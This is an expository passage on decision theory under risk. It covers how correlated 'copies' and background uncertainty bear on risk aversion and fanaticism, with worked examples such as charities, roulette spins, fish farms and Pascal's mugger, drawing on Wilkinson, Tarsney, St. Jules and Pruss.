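With 10¹⁵ donors and independent gifts, each donor to Charity T will almost certainly fail, but together they will almost certainly save about ten times as many people as they would through Charity A. With a million donors, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anybody benefits. Accepting the gamble requires a special willingness to bet on tiny probabilities only in the second case.

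| Donor, following EDT | A million donors: one chance in a million of any success | 10¹⁵ donors: success all but certain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Charity T | Charity T |
| Square-root utility | Charity A | Charity T |
| Average capped at 100 lives per donor | Charity A | Charity T |
| Ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 | Charity A | Charity T |
| Exponential utility with *c* = 1,000 | Charity A | Charity A |

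The three donors in the middle accept the local long shot only when it isn't a long shot for the world. In this case, correlated choice changes their behaviour without making them fanatical about the world. The donor with square-root utility would still accept a long shot for the world if the prize were large enough, because that utility is unbounded, but the donor with the capped average would not accept one for any prize.

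Each donor must also have good reason to believe that the others exist. If a donor thinks there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁵ others, it is again very unlikely that any gift to Charity T will succeed anywhere in the world. The same is true if the gifts all succeed or fail together, because extra donors then don't raise the chance that at least one gift succeeds.

### From every finite number to infinity

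The agent with exponential utility and *c* = 10 prefers the certain rescues for every finite number of copies, though the difference between the two options shrinks as the number of copies grows. According to Wilkinson, the agent would prefer the spins if there were infinitely many copies, because the spins would then lead to a better world with probability 1.

This reversal requires an assumption about her utility function. If she considers only the total number of lives saved, both infinite worlds have the maximum utility of 1 and she is indifferent. To prefer the spins, she has to give one infinite world a higher utility than another. A bounded function can do this, for example by approaching 1 as finite totals grow and giving infinite worlds utilities between 1 and 2. But her attitude to finite gambles doesn't determine which of those utilities each infinite world should get, or whether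 any should be above 1.

If she ranks infinite worlds in this way, even a small chance of infinitely many copies can decide her choice. Suppose either 1,000 agents or infinitely many choose alike. In the finite case, both options bring her so close to utility 1 that the certain rescues are better by only about 2 × 10⁻¹². If she values the improvement in the infinite case at just 0.001, she should spin whenever the probability of infinitely many copies is above about two in a billion. The cap on her utility stops huge finite prizes from dominating her choices, but it also leaves so little at stake in the finite case that an unlikely infinite case can outweigh it.

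### Similar verdicts without evidential decision theory

An agent can be pushed towards risk neutrality even if she has no copies or follows CDT. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) argues for this using stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Hardly anyone thinks it rational to choose a dominated option, and expected utility theory rules out such choices for every strictly increasing utility function, bounded or not. Tarsney suggests that rationality requires only that agents avoid dominated options.

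A single spin doesn't dominate a certain rescue, because it gives a lower chance of saving at least one person. But it can dominate if the agent cares about the world's total value and is very uncertain what that total is. For any target total, a certain rescue makes the difference between missing and reaching it only if the rest of the world falls short by no more than one life. A winning spin makes the difference if the shortfall is no more than 38 lives. If all these shortfalls are about equally likely given the agent's uncertainty, a winning spin is 38 times as likely as a certain rescue to make the difference. She wins one time in 37, so the spin gives her a slightly better chance of reaching the target. If this is true of every target, the spin dominates.

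The uncertainty has to be wide, and the probabilities of extreme totals must not shrink too quickly. Tarsney often uses a Laplace distribution, which has a central peak and tails that shrink exponentially. With that distribution, the spin dominates the certain rescue if the middle half of the probability spans at least about 960 lives. The same range is enough if she follows EDT and any finite number of copies spin independently.

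The exponential agent with *c* = 10 has an expected utility of minus infinity for both options, so her theory doesn't rank them. This happens because the Laplace distribution has so much uncertainty and allows the world's total to be negative, while her utility function has no lower limit. She is therefore not the counterexample she appears to be, even though independent background value normally cancels out of her decision. If her utility were bounded below as well as above, and always increased with value, she would have to spin.

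Long shots need much more background uncertainty to be dominant. In one of Tarsney's examples, an option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. The agent is 95% confident that the background value lies within a range of 1,000 lives. The option has a higher expected value than doing nothing if the chance of saving two people is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. If the option might save 2,000 people instead of two, these thresholds fall to 0.025% and about 0.3%, so the threshold for dominance is more than ten times the threshold for higher expected value.

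When the prize is astronomical, a long shot can dominate a sure good only if its probability of success is at least roughly the size of the sure good divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. For Charity T to dominate Charity A, that width would have to be about 10¹² lives. For Charity Z, which has one chance in 10²⁶ of success, it would have to be about 10²⁶ lives. Tarsney finds it quite plausible that our uncertainty about the universe covers more than 10¹¹ lives. Charity T is therefore close to the threshold, while a donor may well be free to refuse Charity Z.

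This differs from ignoring tiny probabilities, because the threshold depends on what the agent would give up and how uncertain she is about everything else. Below it, she may choose either option. Tarsney also leaves open whether the probabilities are causal or evidential, so she can't avoid the conclusion by rejecting EDT. She can avoid it if she cares only about the difference she makes, because the background value then cancels out.

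Tarsney's argument is strongest in a finite universe, where Wilkinson's argument leaves the most exceptions. Tarsney considers an infinite universe the most serious objection to the case for wide background uncertainty, but says little about how to answer it. Tarsney's argument also requires the background value to be independent of the gamble. A bet on a roulette wheel easily meets this condition, but a donation to a charity might not if the charity's success depends on facts that also determine how well things go elsewhere.

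## When copies win and lose together

The argument that copies average out risk also assumes that the outcome of one copy's gamble is independent of the others. If a million people each spin a roulette wheel because they reason alike, their choices match but their results vary, so the wins and losses average out. But if they all fund the same untested drug and it doesn't work, every gift is wasted. Whether the drug works is a shared uncertainty, an unknown that makes many copies' gambles succeed or fail together. Correlated choices only increase the number of gambles. Whether that is safer depends on how strongly the outcomes are correlated.

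### How much risk averaging can remove

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how far results tend to stray from their expected value. Shalizi (2022), in *A Simple Non-Stationary Mean Ergodic Theorem*, shows that the variance of an average of *n* quantities is the sum of all their covariances divided by *n*². Suppose each gamble has variance *s*² and every pair of gambles has the same correlation *r*. The sum then contains *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *r* × *s*², so the variance of the average is

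*s*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

The variance shrinks towards zero as *n* grows if *r* is zero, but it never falls below *r* × *s*² if *r* is positive. With a correlation of 0.01, for example, the average of infinitely many gambles has the same variance as the average of 100 independent ones.

### One life for sure, or a coin toss for three

Wilkinson illustrates dependence with a choice between saving one person for certain and a 50% chance of saving three. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average. If she is alone, the square-root agent refuses the gamble because its expected utility is ½ × √3, or about 0.87, while the certain rescue is worth 1.

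If a second agent makes the same choice and tosses a separate coin, together they have one chance in four of saving nobody, one in two of saving three people and one in four of saving six. The expected utility is ½ × √3 + ¼ × √6, or about 1.48. Two certain rescues are worth √2, or about 1.41, so the first agent switches to the gamble.

Suppose a single coin decides the result for everyone. With *n* agents, the gamble saves either 3*n* people or nobody, so its expected utility is ½ × √(3*n*), or about 0.87 × √*n*. The certain rescues are worth more, √*n*, so she never switches to the gamble, however many copies she has.

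She may not know whether the coin is shared. Let *q* be the probability that it is. If there are very many copies and their coins are separate, they save almost exactly 1.5 people each, which is worth about 1.22 × √*n*. She therefore gambles only if

0.87 × *q* + 1.22 × (1 − *q*) > 1,

which requires *q* to be below about 0.63. With fewer copies, the limit is lower. It is 0.25 for two agents and 0.61 for ten.

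The limit also depends on how much better the gamble is on average. The table gives the highest probability of a shared result at which each of two risk-averse agents would still gamble instead of saving one person for certain, with no limit on the number of copies. The *p*² agent counts every life equally but squares the probability of each improvement.

| Gamble | Expected lives saved | Limit for square-root agent | Limit for *p*² agent |
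|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 37 chance of saving 38 | 1.03 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 2 chance of saving 3 | 1.5 | 63% | 42% |
| Charity B: 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000 | 10 | 76% | 70% |
| Charity T: 1 in a trillion chance of saving 10 trillion | 10 | 68% | 68% |

In the roulette example, both agents would spin if the million wheels were independent, but a 2% chance that all the wheels stop at the same number is enough to make them choose the certain rescue. The charities save ten times as many people on average as a certain rescue, so both agents accept them unless a shared result is quite likely.

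The correlation alone doesn't determine what a risk-averse agent should do. When the coin is shared with probability *q*, the correlation between any two results is also *q*, so the square-root agent refuses at a correlation of 0.64. Suppose instead that each agent tosses her own coin, but an unknown fact biases all the coins in the same direction, so the gambles are either all 90% likely to succeed or all 10% likely. The correlation is again 0.64, but she accepts if she has enough copies, because even in the bad case they save an average of 0.3 people each. With a single shared coin, the worst case is that nobody is saved anywhere, and the worst case matters more to her than the correlation.

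These figures count only the lives at stake in the gambles. If the square-root agent applies her utility function to everything of value in the world, she takes even the shared coin as long as the rest of the world contains more than one secure life for every eight agents. For the *p*² agent, uncertainty about the rest of the world can mean that having copies makes her more cautious. Suppose this uncertainty is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives. Acting alone, she takes the coin toss, because three lives are few compared with that uncertainty. If 10,000 agents share the coin, the gamble saves either 30,000 people or nobody, and she chooses the certain rescues. She switches at about 1,100 agents if her uncertainty about the rest of the world doesn't grow with their number. A causal decision theorist with the same attitude to risk would gamble however many copies there were,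 so here accepting EDT makes an agent more cautious.

### Whether correlations fade with distance

Wilkinson accepts that one agent's result can be evidence about another's. If the coin toss represents a rescue strategy, its success in one place suggests it will work elsewhere too. But Wilkinson replies that a law of large numbers can hold without independence. According to a 1927 theorem by Sergei Bernstein, the average of many dependent gambles with the same probabilities and prizes still approaches the expected value of a single gamble if their variance is bounded and the correlation between two of them approaches zero as they get further apart in the sequence.

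Wilkinson thinks real moral decisions meet both conditions. If the stakes are limited, so is the variance. And the further away another agent is, the less our results should indicate about hers.

Even if correlations do fade, these conditions aren't quite enough for the infinite argument. Shalizi proves that an average converges in probability if the sum of the covariances grows more slowly than *n*², which Bernstein's conditions guarantee. So in any large enough region, the average is very likely to be close to the expected value. But the average can still stray from it occasionally, at ever greater distances. Expansionism ranks one infinite world above another only if the first stays ahead at every distance beyond some limit. To rule out the exceptions, correlations generally have to fade fast enough, and Wilkinson doesn't argue that they do. A somewhat stronger assumption would fill this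 gap.

St. Jules objects, more seriously, that many correlations don't fade at all. Part of the objection is technical. In the main text, Wilkinson requires only that the other gambles' correlation with the agent's own gamble approach zero. Suppose the agent tosses her own coin and everyone else shares another. Nobody's result is correlated with hers, so the condition holds, but the others still win or lose together. Wilkinson gives a stricter condition in a footnote, which excludes this case by allowing each gamble to be correlated above any given level with only finitely many others.

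St. Jules gives two reasons why an infinite universe would violate the stricter condition. First, it should contain infinitely many nearly identical agents in nearly identical situations. Second, agents everywhere are uncertain about the same general facts, such as what a creature needs to be conscious, how hard it is to align AI with human values, how prone powerful individuals are to catastrophic conflict, and how intense suffering can be. Picking out an infinite series of agents whose results are unrelated wouldn't satisfy the condition, because the other agents' results count too.

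The first reason is weaker than it looks. People in identical rooms can toss fair coins and get different results. Even if some hidden detail of the room determines how a coin lands, that detail will vary among agents who have the same evidence, so their results will still average out. The second reason is much stronger, because a general fact holds everywhere. If fish are conscious here, creatures with the same brains are conscious in every galaxy. If the good a donor's gift does depends on whether fish are conscious, the gifts of the donor's infinitely many copies depend on it in the same way.

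So Wilkinson's reply works for roulette wheels and accidents of local history, but not for gambles on how the world works in general. Many gambles involve both. Whether a vaccine can work at all may be a fact shared by all the copies, while whether a given shipment arrives in time is mostly local luck.

### Dealing with the shared facts first

St. Jules also suggests how to repair the argument. For each way the shared facts might be, the agent uses the law of large numbers to work out how her options would turn out. She then combines the results, weighting each by its probability. Local luck averages out within each case, but she remains uncertain which case is real.

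Suppose donors can fund fish farms in hungry regions. Each farm has a 50% chance of operating. If it operates, it saves six people; otherwise it does nothing. If fish are conscious, the suffering on a working farm is as bad as the loss of eight lives. The donors think there is a 60% chance that fish are not conscious.

| | Fish not conscious (60%) | Fish conscious (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
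| Charity A, per donor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fish farms, average per donor | 3 | −1 | 1.4 |

A risk-neutral donor funds the farms. For the *p*² donor with a great many copies, the farms are worth −1 + 0.6² × 4, or 0.44 per donor, so she chooses Charity A. She would fund the farms only if she were more than about 71% confident that fish are not conscious, while a risk-neutral donor would need to be more than 50% confident. If their confidence is between 50% and about 71%, the two donors disagree however many copies they have.

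Having infinitely many copies doesn't settle the disagreement either. The farms lead to a better world with probability 1 if fish are not conscious, and to a worse world with probability 1 if fish are conscious. Neither option is sure to be better, so Guaranteed Betterness, the principle that supports risk neutrality in the infinite case, doesn't apply. The donor's attitude to risk still affects how she weighs a 60% chance of an infinitely better world against a 40% chance of an infinitely worse one.

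St. Jules still sees copies as some reason to be less risk-averse, and suggests a lower standard than near certainty. If a risky option is usually more likely than not to beat the safe one, and doesn't lose by more than it wins by, that may be enough reason to give up risk aversion in practice. The fish farms meet this standard, since they are better by two lives per donor with a probability of 60% and worse by two with a probability of 40%. But this will not persuade someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, because a 40% chance of making the whole world worse is the kind of risk she wants to avoid.

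### A mugger whose claim is the same everywhere

Shared uncertainty matters most for the muggers and long shots that started the dispute about fanaticism. Bostrom's mugger claims powers from the Seventh Dimension. Whether such powers exist is presumably a fact about reality as a whole, so if they don't exist, every mugger who claims them is lying.

Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that anyone has such powers, and that if so, each mugger who claims them has a 1% chance of being honest, independently of the rest. In general, if the shared fact has probability *P* and each claim is true with probability *h* given that fact, the chance that at least one of *n* payments succeeds is

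*P* × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*],

which can never exceed *P*. Her own payment has one chance in 10¹⁷ of succeeding. If a million copies also face muggers and pay, the chance of a success somewhere rises to about one in 10¹⁵. More copies don't raise it any further. They only increase the number of people saved if the powers exist and the amount of money lost if they don't.

A risk-neutral agent with copies therefore hands over her wallet if and only if she would have done so alone. If she does hand it over, her choice is fanatical for the whole world as well as locally, because almost certainly nobody anywhere will benefit.

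The same is true of Charity T if its success depends on a single fact. However many donors choose it, the chance that anyone benefits is still one in a trillion. The three cautious donors who accepted it when 10¹⁵ gifts were independent (those with square-root utility, an average capped at 100 lives, or a cut-off at one in 1,000) therefore return to Charity A. But they need only moderate confidence that the gifts are independent to accept Charity T. The square-root donor needs to be more than about 32% confident, and the other two more than about 10%.

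Copies can therefore make a long shot a reasonable bet for a cautious agent when success depends on local luck, but they don't help when it depends on an unlikely theory. This is true even if a single donor's chance of success is the same in both cases. Many of the gambles that make fanaticism seem absurd, including Pascal's original wager on the existence of God, depend on an unlikely theory.

### Gambles too extreme to average out

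Even independent gambles may not average out if their prizes are extreme enough. *Expected utility maximization* (Pruss 2022) describes infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and up. Person *n* can give up half a unit of utility for one chance in 2^*n* of winning 2^*n* units. Each person's expected winnings are one unit, so everyone who maximises expected utility accepts. But the chances of winning shrink so quickly that the expected number of winners is only one. With probability 1, finitely many people win a finite total, and infinitely many others lose half a unit each.

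A larger group is less likely to make a profit. The first 100 people have a combined expected gain of 50 units but only about a 3% chance of making any profit. For the first million people, the chance is about four in a million. In the infinite case, the argument for risk neutrality instead supports refusing the gambles, because refusing them leads to a better world with probability 1.

This result requires the larger gambles to be extremely rare. If each of Pruss's gambles occurred at a fixed frequency throughout the universe, the law of large numbers would apply again and the people who paid would gain overall. A fixed frequency is more plausible than a series of gambles that each happen only once in Garriga and Vilenkin's picture of an infinite universe, because every possible situation recurs endlessly there.

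Limiting the variance isn't enough to prevent the problem. In another example from Pruss's *The Law of Large Numbers and infinite run payoffs* (2022), person *n* (starting from 2) has one chance in *n*² of winning *n* units and otherwise loses 1/(2*n*) of a unit. The variance is never more than 2, every gamble has a positive expected value, and the average result approaches the average expected value, as the law of large numbers predicts. But with probability 1, only finitely many people win, and the small losses add up to infinity. This can happen because the expected gains shrink towards zero. If they all stayed above some fixed positive amount and the strong law of large numbers still applied, the running total would eventually become positive and stay positive. Wilkinson's argument is about copies who all face much the same choice, so their expected gains do stay above a fixed amount.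 The argument would be harder to extend to a policy of maximising expected value in every decision, large or small.

A more practical problem arises if the expected value of the future is undefined. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, describes a model in which life spreads to clusters of planets so far apart that they can no longer affect one another. Each cluster may die out or found another, and founding another is at least as likely. The total amount of life could then be enormous, and it might be mostly happy or mostly miserable. The probability of an extreme total falls so slowly as the total grows that the expected gains and expected losses are both infinite. Subtracting one infinity from the other gives no answer, so the model's expected value is undefined. If an agent gives the model any probability above zero, the expected value of the whole future is undefined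 too.

Wilkinson points out that the average of many independent copies of such a prospect is just as spread out as a single copy. Bernstein's theorem doesn't apply either, because the variance isn't bounded. So the argument that copies make agents risk-neutral covers decisions with limited stakes, such as whom to rescue, but not gambles on the value of the entire future, the kind that most often leads to fanaticism.

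Risk sensitivity has an advantage in these cases because an agent can compare her options if her utility function flattens out enough for both very good and very bad outcomes. Plain expected value theory doesn't even rank saving a child above doing nothing. Wilkinson shows that a risk-neutral agent can also compare her options by using a rule called Invariant Value Theory. She ignores an equally small probability at the best and worst ends of the range, calculates the expected value of what remains, and finds the value it approaches as the ignored probability shrinks to zero. If the good and bad futures are perfectly balanced, that value is zero.

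Wilkinson acknowledges that the rule violates the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option should never change which is better. The rule also has the fanatical consequence that, if the model's good futures are more likely than its bad ones, making the good ones even slightly more likely is better than saving any finite number of people today. An agent with bounded utility can choose to save the people instead if the increase in probability is small enough.
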